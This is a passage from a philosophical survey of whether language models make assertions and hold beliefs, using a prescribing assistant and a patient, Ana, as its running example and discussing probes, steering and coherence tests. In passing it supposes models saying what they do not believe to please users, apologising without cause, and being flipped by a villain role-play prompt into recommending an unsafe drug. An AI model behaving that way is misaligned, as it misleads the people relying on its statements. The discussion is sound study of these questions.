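Some philosophers rule out machine assertion at an earlier stage, because they think a chatbot's sentences have no meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) start with how speakers' intentions resolve ambiguity. "There is something in the boot" is about a car when some British speakers say it and about footwear when a Canadian does, and the speaker's intention determines which variety of English is in use. Intentions also determine what words like "it" and "tall" refer to. Since any string of letters could have meant something else under other conventions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that every use of language needs an intention to connect it with one set of conventions. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so "M is not safe for Ana" means nothing when a model produces it, although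 readers can still learn from it.

The obvious reply is that many things have meaning without having intentions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the examples of maps, diagrams and inscriptions, which people use, correct and draw conclusions from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that a mapmaker had intentions even if the map has none. The argument therefore depends on whether anything in a language model functions as an intention. Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Todd and colleagues, who found compact internal states that represent tasks such as translating a text or naming a country's capital. The researchers could start or stop a task across many texts by altering these states. A state that reliably keeps "it" referring to M through a long answer would do much of what a speaker's intention does.

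In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen allows that models may have intentions but denies that they can have intentions about minds. Tiehen starts from an analysis of assertion in which a speaker intends to produce a belief in a hearer, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Having such an intention requires a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain behaviour. Tiehen takes a theory of mind to be a theory about causes, such as that fear causes flight, so a system that cannot understand causes cannot have one.

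The claim that language models cannot understand causes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Church records from Murcia in Spain show that a day was 71 per cent more likely to bring rain if the church there had held prayers for rain during the month before. Praying probably did not bring the rain. Droughts led people to pray, and in that region droughts also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, do(Prayer) means that someone makes the prayer happen, whatever the weather. The records support

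P(Rain | Prayer) > P(Rain)

but they do not establish

P(Rain | do(Prayer)) > P(Rain).

Pearl argues that no system can infer causes from correlations unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and that standard deep learning models have none. Tiehen takes this as a premise and acknowledges that other researchers disagree.

The premise is doubtful for language models because their training text contains more than correlations. It includes reports of experiments, in which people intervened, and many statements about what causes what. A medical student can learn from a trial report that stopping a drug prevents kidney damage without running the trial. The analysis of assertion may also be too demanding. Williams and Bayne note that adults often converse using cruder cues than full reasoning about each other's minds.

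Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, ties assertion to a moral attitude. When a speaker tells a hearer something and the hearer comes to know it that way, the speaker normally has "discursive respect", meaning that she takes proper account of the hearer's purpose in the conversation and acts accordingly. The hearer then owes her the same respect. Almotahari argues that nobody owes such respect to a language model, so the model cannot have it, and that people may learn from models as they learn from a reliable clock. But Almotahari defines respect as a disposition, and a chatbot that adapts its answer to what Ana's carer needs to know seems to have something close to that disposition. A reader who agrees could conclude that people owe the chatbot some consideration in conversation, or that respect does not always have to be returned.

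### Make-believe

If chatbots assert nothing, it is puzzling that people talk to them as though they did. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, watched his secretary start a conversation with it and then ask him to leave the room. He concluded that a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks she was more likely playing a game of make-believe. On this view, people who talk to a chatbot imagine that it is speaking to them, much as an audience imagines that a wooden dagger is real.

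Make-believe can still teach people about the world. Someone who is told that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot to work out where the town is. On Mallory's account, Ana's carer similarly imagines that the assistant has told her M is unsafe, and she learns something about M by doing so if the assistant is reliable.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, since the chatbot is only a better prop. They think language models come closer to real speakers in substance as well as in appearance. The carer also doesn't seem to be pretending. She reads a sentence, believes it and throws away the tablets, without ever having to imagine a speaker. Mallory restricts the theory to the chatbots of 2023 and allows that later systems might have what speaking requires.

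### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have some of the features of assertion or weaker forms of them. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She only partly understands her words, what others think and the norms of conversation, but she is on the way to asserting. Williams and Bayne find partial evidence that chatbots have understanding, beliefs, intentions and sensitivity to norms. The thermometer with the button isn't even a proto-asserter, because it cannot explain its readings or do anything with words except report a temperature.

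Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that an act either is an assertion or isn't, just as it either is or isn't a promise or a bet. This objection has little force against the idea that ability comes in degrees, but it is more serious for the idea that answerability does. The carer needs to know whether she may rely on what the assistant wrote and refer other people to it, and "to some extent" doesn't tell her much. Parents avoid this problem with toddlers by not holding them to what they say, but people want to be able to hold a prescribing assistant to what it says.

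Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, would revise the theories instead. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a borrower, Lucie, a credit score of 550, after which her bank refuses her a mortgage. The network has no beliefs or intentions in the ordinary sense, yet it seems natural to say that it classed Lucie as a poor risk. Cappelen and Dever suspect that philosophers have mistaken accidental features of human speech for essential ones, and they recommend abstracting from these features until the theories fit machines too. They explain commitment by the function that a state has in a system because of the system's history. Developers trained SmartCredit to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, so the function of its outputs is to rank borrowers.

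Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have neither worked out a revised theory of assertion nor shown that it would be better than existing ones. Function alone is also a weak criterion, since a thermometer's reading has a function too. SmartCredit is a poor candidate for making assertions by Brandom's standard because it cannot respond when Lucie asks for its reasons. Language models can respond, so Cappelen and Dever's conclusion is more plausible for them than for SmartCredit.

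### Who is answerable for a machine's statement?

One proposal is that the machine speaks for somebody else. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. The father is responsible for the request even though his daughter says the words. Green and Michel describe a police department that deploys an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine the system issues. A hospital could adopt the same policy towards its prescribing assistant, and it would then be asserting that M is unsafe for Ana when the assistant writes this.

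Proxy assertion works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has adopted such a policy. The developer did not write the sentence about M, has never heard of Ana and probably warns users to check what the chatbot writes. Butlin and Viebahn raise a further objection, which Williams and Bayne endorse. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it is unlike a proxy who only reads out a script and asserts nothing herself. A proxy who chooses her own words, such as a press officer, makes assertions about what her employer thinks, so she must meet the same conditions for assertion as an ordinary speaker.

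In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr concludes that there is often nobody suitable to hold to account for what a chatbot says. A speaker owes the truth to the particular person she addresses. If an assistant tells a man in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight, but eight is the start time in Hong Kong, the man has a complaint against whoever told him. The developer did not tell him, and the assistant seems unable to owe him anything. So either chatbots do not really speak, which would leave people without words for what chatbots do, or people need a broader notion of responsibility that includes machines. Löhr prefers the broader notion.

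*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that people remain responsible however capable machines become. Fenoglio reads Brandom as holding that a speaker is someone whom others can challenge and sanction, and who bears the consequences when they withdraw her entitlements. Being a speaker is a position in a human practice, like being a witness in court, and testing a system's abilities cannot show that it holds that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it to machines.

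MacFarlane's three commitments make the disagreement easier to resolve, because different parties can meet different commitments. If Ana's carer asks why M is unsafe, the assistant is better placed to give reasons than a hospital director who never saw the answer. The assistant can also withdraw the claim in their conversation, though only the hospital can reliably trace everyone else who relied on it. If Ana comes to harm, only the hospital or the developer can pay compensation. So a machine may do much of what an asserter has to do while people keep the liability. A hospital that deploys such an assistant should accept that liability in advance, because the carer cannot be expected to work out afterwards who made the assertion.

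### The special case of "therefore p"

A conclusion is an unusual thing to assert, because it may add nothing to what the participants have already accepted. In Stalnaker's model of conversation, the participants share a common ground of accepted claims, and W is the set of possible situations in which all of those claims are true. Accepting a new assertion removes from W the situations in which it is false. Treat each claim as the set of situations in which it is true. If the carer and the assistant have both accepted A and B, then

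W ⊆ (A ∩ B) ⊆ C, so W ∩ C = W.

Stating C rules out none of the situations in W. Stalnaker requires an assertion to be true in some but not all of those situations, and says that asserting what people already presuppose is attempting "to do something that is already done". Real listeners do learn from conclusions, because they have not worked out everything that follows from what they accept. But the model fits one common use of "therefore", which is to point out what follows from someone else's premises. If the carer supplied both premises, the assistant may only have pointed out what follows from them.

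The carer's question is the simplest clue. "What follows from these two sentences?" invites a report, whereas "Can Ana take M?" invites an assertion. Moore's sentence supplies a test. The assistant can add "but I don't think M is unsafe for her, because the rule is too broad" without oddity if it is only reporting C, but not if it has asserted C.

An objection to B also distinguishes asserting C from reporting that it follows from B. An assistant that asserted C because of B has to find other support for C or withdraw it, while the objection doesn't affect a mere report. The carer can also ask a question outside the exercise, such as whether to throw the tablets away. An assistant that had only reported what follows should answer that this depends on whether the premises are true.

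A later retraction is evidence about what the system's earlier statement asserted, because speakers can take back only what they have put forward. If the system says "That doesn't follow after all", it is withdrawing a report about the argument. If it says "I was wrong to say that M is unsafe", it is treating its earlier sentence as an assertion about M. Neither retraction shows that the system had believed the conclusion, because speakers can also retract lies.

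A chatbot's retraction may be weak evidence that it asserted anything, because chatbots may retract far too readily. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce the form of an apology because they echo what people say, and that they are probably not the kind of agent that can apologise. A chatbot might likewise write "I apologise, I was wrong about M" after an exercise in which it had claimed nothing about M. An experimenter could test this by having a system write "Therefore M is not safe for Ana" both in a logic exercise and in reply to a carer's real request for advice, then raising the same objection to B each time. If the system apologises equally in both cases, its apology is no evidence that it asserted anything. If it maintains in the exercise that the conclusion follows from the premises, but withdraws its advice to the carer, it has at least distinguished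 what the premises imply from what it told her.

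## What would it take for a system to believe its conclusion?

Whether a system that has derived "M is not safe for Ana" also believes it depends on what belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. In 1979 the American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a permissive standard: people may ascribe a belief to a machine when this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful if it helps them understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. Thermostats are simple enough to understand without ascribing beliefs to them, and he thought the practice would be most useful for machines whose structure people understand poorly. A prescribing assistant built on a language model is such a machine. A pharmacist who hears that it believes M is unsafe for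 Ana can predict what it will do with Ana's next prescription, which she could not work out from the model's billions of weights.

The philosopher David Chalmers is more cautious about thermostats. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he grants that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, but not that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense. He also stresses that we can know which claim a system represents without knowing whether the system believes it. A system that represents "M is unsafe for Ana" might believe the claim, suppose it for the sake of argument or, if it were malicious, be trying to make it true.

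### Belief as an explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists, such as the American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these explain its behaviour well enough. Its inner workings and conscious experience matter only insofar as they affect what it does or would do. On this view, the assistant believes that M is unsafe for Ana if that belief, together with a desire to keep her well, best explains its behaviour. It leaves M off her prescriptions, questions a doctor who orders M, and would warn a nurse about to give it to her.

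An interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, because the same conduct fits many combinations of them. Let p be the probability the assistant gives to M being unsafe for Ana, L the harm M would do if it is unsafe, and g the advantage of M over the next best drug. An assistant that weighs these up prescribes M only if

g > pL.

Suppose the harm L is 100 and the gain g is 5. An assistant that thinks M is probably safe, with p at 0.20, weighs a gain of 5 against an expected harm of 20 and avoids M. An assistant that is nearly sure M is unsafe, with p at 0.95, weighs 5 against 95 and also avoids it. If the other drugs stopped working and g rose to 50, only the first assistant would prescribe M. But this test assumes that both assistants put L at 100. An assistant that put L at 1,000 would refuse M whether g was 5 or 50, even with p at 0.20. So a single refusal to prescribe M is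 weak evidence of belief, and an interpretationist needs to know how the assistant behaves across many cases.

Davidson let his interpreter use only behaviour. As Chalmers explains, another American philosopher, David Lewis, set a similar task but let the interpreter use every physical fact about the subject. For a language model, those facts include the activations, which the interpreter might use to tell the two assistants apart without waiting for the other drugs to fail.

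In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that if interpretationism is right, cases in which a language model uses a new name to refer to something are direct evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence and accepts this argument should become more confident that language models have beliefs, though they do not claim to have shown that interpretationism is right.

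Murray Shanahan also ties belief to behaviour. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he points out that a bare language model does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He ranks such systems by sophistication and thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats for the more sophisticated ones. An assistant that checks Ana's records and cancels an order for M is a much better candidate for believing that M is unsafe than a network that only computes a high probability for "not" after "M is".

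### Belief on the surface

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view that gives experience a role. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he argues that belief depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on a system's deep architecture. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever kind of brain produces those dispositions. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them and think less of a friend's taste when he wears them.

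His argument for this is partly practical. Suppose a person and an alien both recoil from plaid dungarees and act, reason and feel alike in every other way, but their brains work differently. If we reserved "belief" for the person, we would soon need another word for what the two have in common, and that word would be more useful. People want to know what a friend believes so that they can tell what she will do, infer and feel, and they seldom care how her brain stores the belief.

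Schwitzgebel includes feelings among the dispositions that make up a belief because they are part of what people care about. A nurse who believes that M is unsafe for Ana would be alarmed to see her swallow a tablet of it. An assistant with no conscious experience would have no such feelings, so Schwitzgebel would count it as at best an in-between case of belief, even if it behaved exactly as the nurse does.

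People keep their beliefs when they are not thinking about them, so the view that belief requires consciousness cannot require a believer to have relevant experiences the whole time she holds the belief. It can still require that she would have certain experiences if the question came up. The nurse's alarm does seem to be part of what her colleagues mean when they call her convinced. But it gives them little extra reason to expect her to keep M away from Ana, and an assistant without feelings could be just as reliable at that.

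Schwitzgebel expects disagreement about machine consciousness to last a long time. To let people talk about machines in the meantime, he introduces "belief*", which keeps the behavioural conditions for belief and drops the conscious ones. Adapted to Ana's case, a language model believes* that M is unsafe for her if:

- It consistently says so, or says something equivalent, when someone asks directly.
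- It often says so when this bears on something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies it or writes that it does not know.
- It commonly draws the obvious consequences when they matter, such as that Ana needs a different drug.
- It remains disposed to do all this unless it receives new evidence.

Writing "Therefore M is not safe for Ana" once is far from enough. Schwitzgebel judged that the models of March 2025 did not meet such conditions in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought the same models might well believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Models have improved a great deal since then, but whether a model believes* a claim still has to be judged separately for each claim. A model may believe* a textbook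 fact about kidneys but not a conclusion about Ana that it reached a minute ago.

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon say AI systems "believe" things without qualifying the word. For example, if someone moves the pills that a nursing robot left in a drawer, and the robot still goes straight to that drawer, it will be natural to say that the robot believes the pills are there.

### Quasi-belief

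In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes these systems as having "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes a claim if an interpreter could make sense of its behaviour by ascribing that belief to it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for a new word. Like belief*, quasi-belief leaves open whether a machine has the experiences that go with believing, but it also leaves open whether the right kind of behaviour is enough for belief.

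Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this only postpones the question, because people will eventually have to decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. He quotes Chalmers's admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can quasi-believe that a flat has a certain shape. Congdon thinks Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users, although it seems to differ from a language model in more than degree.

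Chalmers does not offer quasi-belief as a theory of belief, so this complaint does not apply to him, though it would be fair against anyone who did. A hospital that wants to know whether its assistant will prescribe M can find out whether the assistant quasi-believes that M is unsafe without settling what belief is. The word becomes misleading only if people infer "not a real belief" from "at least a quasi-belief", which needs a separate argument.

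Congdon also objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. A model told to play a villain may recommend M to Ana. He concludes that such states are predictions tied to a context and not much like a psychology. This objection is stronger, because belief* and quasi-belief both require some consistency. But an actor playing a villain also recommends things he thinks are dangerous. The model's recommendation counts against belief only if nothing in the system still treats M as unsafe during the role-play, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

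### Representations and dispositions to act

Representationalists, such as the American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that to believe M is unsafe for Ana is to have an internal state that represents M as unsafe for her and plays the right part in producing thought and action. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) divides the question accordingly, asking whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act.

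They take five conditions from theories of representation. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. Researchers could use probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they edited those activations to alter a square, the model's predicted moves changed too. The model also played just as well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had kept out of its training.

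Evidence from larger models bears more directly on derived conclusions. Researchers who traced the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it answers some questions by combining facts it stores separately. A model that combined a rule about kidneys with a fact about M in this way would have an internal state corresponding to its conclusion, in addition to the text it produced.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the case for representation strong, but they leave the question about action open. Coding agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps, break a goal into parts, test their work and revise plans that fail. Beliefs about the code and a desire to reach the goal would naturally explain this behavior. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agents' goals, that each session starts afresh, and that training may have given the agents a mix of competing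 tendencies. The first objection seems weak, since doctors have beliefs and desires even though a hospital tells them what to work on. The second applies less to systems that save notes between sessions.

They think the most serious threat is instability, because slightly different wording can make a model behave very differently. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so in one conversation an assistant could believe that M is unsafe, and in the next it could have no such belief. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe. This second reply could explain away any inconsistency, so it would need independent evidence of what the model believed when it said something else.

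Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to get a clear answer sooner than interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. Representationalists' verdict on Ana's assistant would depend on whether some internal state represents M as unsafe for her and guides what the assistant recommends.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for a belief-like representation in a model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Such a representation would be an internal way of marking a sentence as true or false, which the model then uses to determine what it writes. It can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

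To test accuracy, researchers train a probe on sentences about settled facts that the model should know, then check whether it correctly classifies new ones as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a standard because true beliefs would help to explain why models succeed at so many tasks. But a probe can pass this test without tracking truth, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth in any usable set of sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had scored above 80 per cent on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negative sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Those probes could not have shown whether a model believed "M is not safe for Ana", because that is also a negative sentence.

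Coherence requires the probe to give matching results for sentences that mean the same and to respect logic. It should treat "M is not safe for Ana" and "Ana cannot safely take M" alike. If it gives probabilities, then for the conclusion C and any other claim D they should satisfy

P(C) + P(not C) = 1 and P(C and D) ≤ P(C).

Researchers can run this test without knowing whether M is safe. But coherence alone is too weak, because "most people believe this" could pass many of the same checks.

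Uniformity means that the same method of reading the activations works for every subject. Researchers could test for it by training a probe on sentences about cities and checking whether it also works on sentences about medicines. This matters because they can't train a probe on questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might represent truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe could not find them in subjects it wasn't trained on.

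The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation as a believer would. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper, the model was probably using that representation. Similarly, if the assistant uses its representation of "M is not safe for Ana", pushing it towards "false" should make the assistant more willing to prescribe M.

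Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They trained probes on the models' main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, as the use standard requires. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

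These results are good evidence that language models have something like an internal mark for truth. Its coherence is only moderate, which is a weakness for derived conclusions because they are by definition connected to other claims. A model might represent both premises about Ana as true but not C, or represent C as true in one wording but not in another.

A probe's confidence in a single sentence also doesn't measure how easily the model would revise its belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the strength of a belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs. A model might represent C very strongly and yet drop it as soon as someone mentions that the liver clears M.

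### Conclusions from false premises

Accuracy is an awkward standard for deciding whether a system believes a conclusion like C. Suppose the rule about kidneys is false and M is safe for Ana. A doctor who accepted the rule and reasoned from it would falsely believe that M is unsafe for her. *Are language models rational?* (2024) calls truth belief's standard of correctness, so that a false belief is defective. But a defective belief is still a belief, and if researchers required every belief to be accurate, they could never find that a system had drawn a false conclusion and believed it, which is the case people most need to know about.

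Herrmann and Levinstein avoid the worst of this by judging the accuracy of the whole representation rather than of each belief. They test it only on questions where the model's beliefs should be accurate, much as someone learning to interpret a foreign speaker starts with the chairs in the room rather than monetary policy. A representation that passes this test may then reveal false beliefs on other questions.

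They considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, rather than whether they are accurate. They grant that this might be more appealing philosophically, since whoever controls a model's training and prompts can trick it into badly wrong beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test, and because true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. For a conclusion drawn from premises in a prompt, however, it is better to ask whether the belief is reasonable. This is not so hard to test, because the experimenter wrote the premises and knows what follows from them.

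A probe trained on facts about the world may not track what a model has concluded in a conversation. If a user supplies a false rule and the model derives a conclusion C from it, the probe might read "false" because the model's training contradicts C, or "true" because C follows from what the user said. Neither reading is obviously the model's belief. Comparing three prompts would help: one that states the rule as a fact, one that puts "suppose that" before it, and one in which a character says it. If the probe gives the same high reading for C in all three, it is detecting what follows from the text. A reading that rises only when the prompt presents the rule as a fact would be much better evidence that the model believes C.

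### Belief or mere acceptance

Even a representation that passed all four tests might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance in Bratman's sense, because a claim that a system merely accepts could meet the same standards. Belief responds to evidence, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes.

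Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start by observing how a model behaves in many settings. They suggest varying its training and standing instructions, the kinds of request it receives, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Scientists need to see birds flying before they can ask what feathers contribute.

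Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that the usual ways of inferring beliefs from choices would not work for language models, which did little except produce text, made no long-term plans and could not be paid for winning a bet. That was a good reason to look inside the models instead. Coding agents have weakened that reason, because they make long series of choices that researchers can observe and vary.

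The two approaches also work well together. Researchers could tell the prescribing assistant that an adverse reaction to M would be fatal rather than unpleasant, which raises the stakes without changing the evidence that M is unsafe. They could then keep the stakes the same and add a trial in which patients like Ana took M without harm. If the assistant believes C, its confidence should fall when the trial is added but not change when the stakes are raised. If it only accepts C as a precaution, the higher stakes may be enough to make it treat C as settled. A probe could track the representation of C through both changes. Friedman and Duede are right that current collections of true and false sentences cannot test for this, but the sentences limit the test more than the probes do.

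### The case against machine belief

Some critics think these experiments are irrelevant because language models could not have beliefs, whatever the results. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two ways of arguing for this view.

Some argue that a model that understood arithmetic would not fail at easy variations of problems it can solve, so its successes must have another explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people also fail in odd ways at things they can do. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah. Language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry" mainly because they receive words in chunks rather than letter by letter, which is closer to a problem of perception than of reasoning.

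This reply works better for general abilities than for particular beliefs. A student who makes a slip may still understand arithmetic. But if an assistant writes that M is unsafe for Ana, then writes that it is safe for her when a carer rewords the question, the change is evidence that the assistant has no settled belief about whether M is safe for her. A defender of the reply would have to explain why one of the answers does not express what the assistant believes.

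The other deflationary strategy appeals to how models work or how developers trained them. Critics argue that if a model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word, beliefs add nothing to the explanation of its behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that explanations at different levels need not compete. An account of a doctor's neurons does not show that she has no beliefs about M. They add that "it predicts the next word" fits any output equally well, so no one can use it to predict what the assistant will recommend. Saying that the assistant believes M is unsafe does give a prediction, which could turn out wrong. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* similarly concludes that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter, since tracking the truth can be a means to other goals.

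A variant of this strategy holds that models lack the kind of history that belief requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a comparable argument from models' lack of intentions, but it concerns whether a model's sentences have meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that whether a model has beliefs is a separate question. Someone who reads French aloud without understanding it still has beliefs, whatever the French sentences mean when she says them.

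Grzankowski and colleagues end by suggesting that a model may have "F-beliefs", named after Fodor. These are internal states with the right content and effects but perhaps without the feelings and self-awareness of human belief. They insist that F-beliefs are real mental states, though minimal ones, and not just a label. Someone who thinks that every mental state requires consciousness will reject this, and the paper gives her no compelling reason to change her mind. Grzankowski and colleagues have shown that the usual objections fail to rule out belief, but they haven't shown that any model has beliefs.

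### Conclusions the system has not yet drawn

People hold some beliefs in advance and form others only when a question comes up. Most adults already believe that Paris is the capital of France. Few have any belief about whether 1,713 is divisible by 3, but many could add the digits, get 12 and say yes. Before someone asks, they have only a disposition to form the belief. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which a neural network would store in its weights, from active judgements, which would appear in its activations.

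A model's weights may store facts about M and the kidneys, and the conversation may supply the rule and Ana's name, but neither contains the conclusion that M is unsafe for her. Until the model combines them, it has at most a disposition to draw that conclusion. Harman would say the model already believes it implicitly if the step is obvious enough. For Schwitzgebel, the important question is how much of the pattern of dispositions the model already has. A model that would answer correctly if asked, but would otherwise put M on Ana's repeat prescription, has only a small part of it.

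This makes it hard to test whether a model has already drawn a conclusion. Asking "Is M safe for Ana?" may cause the model to form the belief, and so may using a probe, because researchers have to give the model a sentence about M and Ana first. A better test is a task in which the conclusion matters but nobody mentions it, such as listing Ana's medicines for a week's holiday. If the model leaves M out, it has evidently put the premises together, though perhaps only during the task. If it includes M but then says M is unsafe when asked directly, it was disposed to draw the conclusion but did not yet believe it when it wrote the list.

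What a model represents while writing can also conflict with its stored knowledge. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect factual correctness could not separate right answers from wrong ones as the models produced them, even when the same models contradicted those answers when asked a separate checking question. The probes were much better at predicting whether a model would later retract its answer, and steering the models along the probes' directions changed how often they retracted. A probe reading taken as the assistant writes "therefore" may thus reflect a momentary commitment that contradicts the model's stored knowledge.

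The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that beliefs must be open to change, because people ought to revise them in the face of strong evidence, and people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do. A model's weights stay fixed in use, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that its active representations change during a conversation, so Helton's argument allows it active beliefs even if it has no standing ones. On this account, the assistant could believe that M is unsafe for Ana while it works on her case and give up that belief when the pharmacist corrects it. If software copies the conclusion into her record, the assistant will start the next conversation with a note of the conclusion but without believing it, and will have to decide whether to trust the note, as it would if a nurse had written it.

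## Do a system's answers about a conclusion fit together?

Believing that M is unsafe for Ana involves a pattern of answers and choices, so researchers can test for belief by checking whether a model's answers about a conclusion fit together. Most of these tests require only the model's answers, so they also work on closed models.

### A claim and its negation

The simplest test is to ask about a claim p and then about its negation. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave language models some premises and asked two yes-or-no questions: whether p logically follows from them, and whether not-p does. They did not sample an answer. They read off the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" and rescaled each pair to add up to 1. The sum of the two "yes" probabilities is the commitment score:

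c = P(yes to p) + P(yes to not-p).

Premises cannot imply both p and not-p unless they contradict each other. Mohammad and Hasan therefore count any excess over 1 as a violation:

v = max(0, c − 1).

Let p be "M is unsafe for Ana". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 for p and 0.1 for not-p has a commitment score of 0.3 and no violation. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 1.7 and the violation is 0.7. In that case, the model gives "yes" a high probability both when asked whether the premises prove that M is unsafe for Ana and when asked whether they prove that it is not.

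A model can avoid all violations by answering "no" to everything. To detect this, Mohammad and Hasan also recorded how often a model took a side, meaning that one "yes" probability was at least 0.60 and exceeded the other by at least 0.10. They tested four small models, with 1 to 3 billion weights, on 204 logic problems in ordinary English.

| Model | Mean commitment | Mean violation | Took a side | Correct when it took a side |
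|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 79.4% | 34.6% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 41.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 30.9% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% | 80.0% |

Ranking these models by violations alone would put Qwen2.5-3B first, although it took a side on only about 15 of the 204 problems. TinyLlama had a violation on every problem because it leaned towards "yes" whatever the question was.

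Low commitment is sometimes correct. In 62 of the problems neither p nor not-p follows, so a good reasoner should answer "no" to both questions. A perfect reasoner would score 1 on the other 142 problems and 0 on these, for an average of about 0.70. Qwen2.5-1.5B came very close to that average but was right only half the time when it took a side, so an average near 0.70 does not show good reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B withheld judgement on more than nine problems in ten whether or not something followed, which looks like evasion. Results from models this small are weak evidence about current systems, but anyone who tests a larger model could misread its average in the same way.

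Both questions are about what the premises imply, so the test measures derivation, not acceptance. An assistant can correctly answer that "M is unsafe for Ana" follows from A and B while regarding A as false. If researchers instead asked whether p is true, they would have to read the scores differently. The probabilities of p and not-p should add up to 1, so 0.2 and 0.1 would be incoherent. But a model with no "don't know" option might answer "no" to both questions to avoid taking a side. Asking both kinds of question would be more informative. An assistant that says C follows from A and B but also says C is false should reject at least one of the premises.

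### Steps that a model rejects in its own proofs

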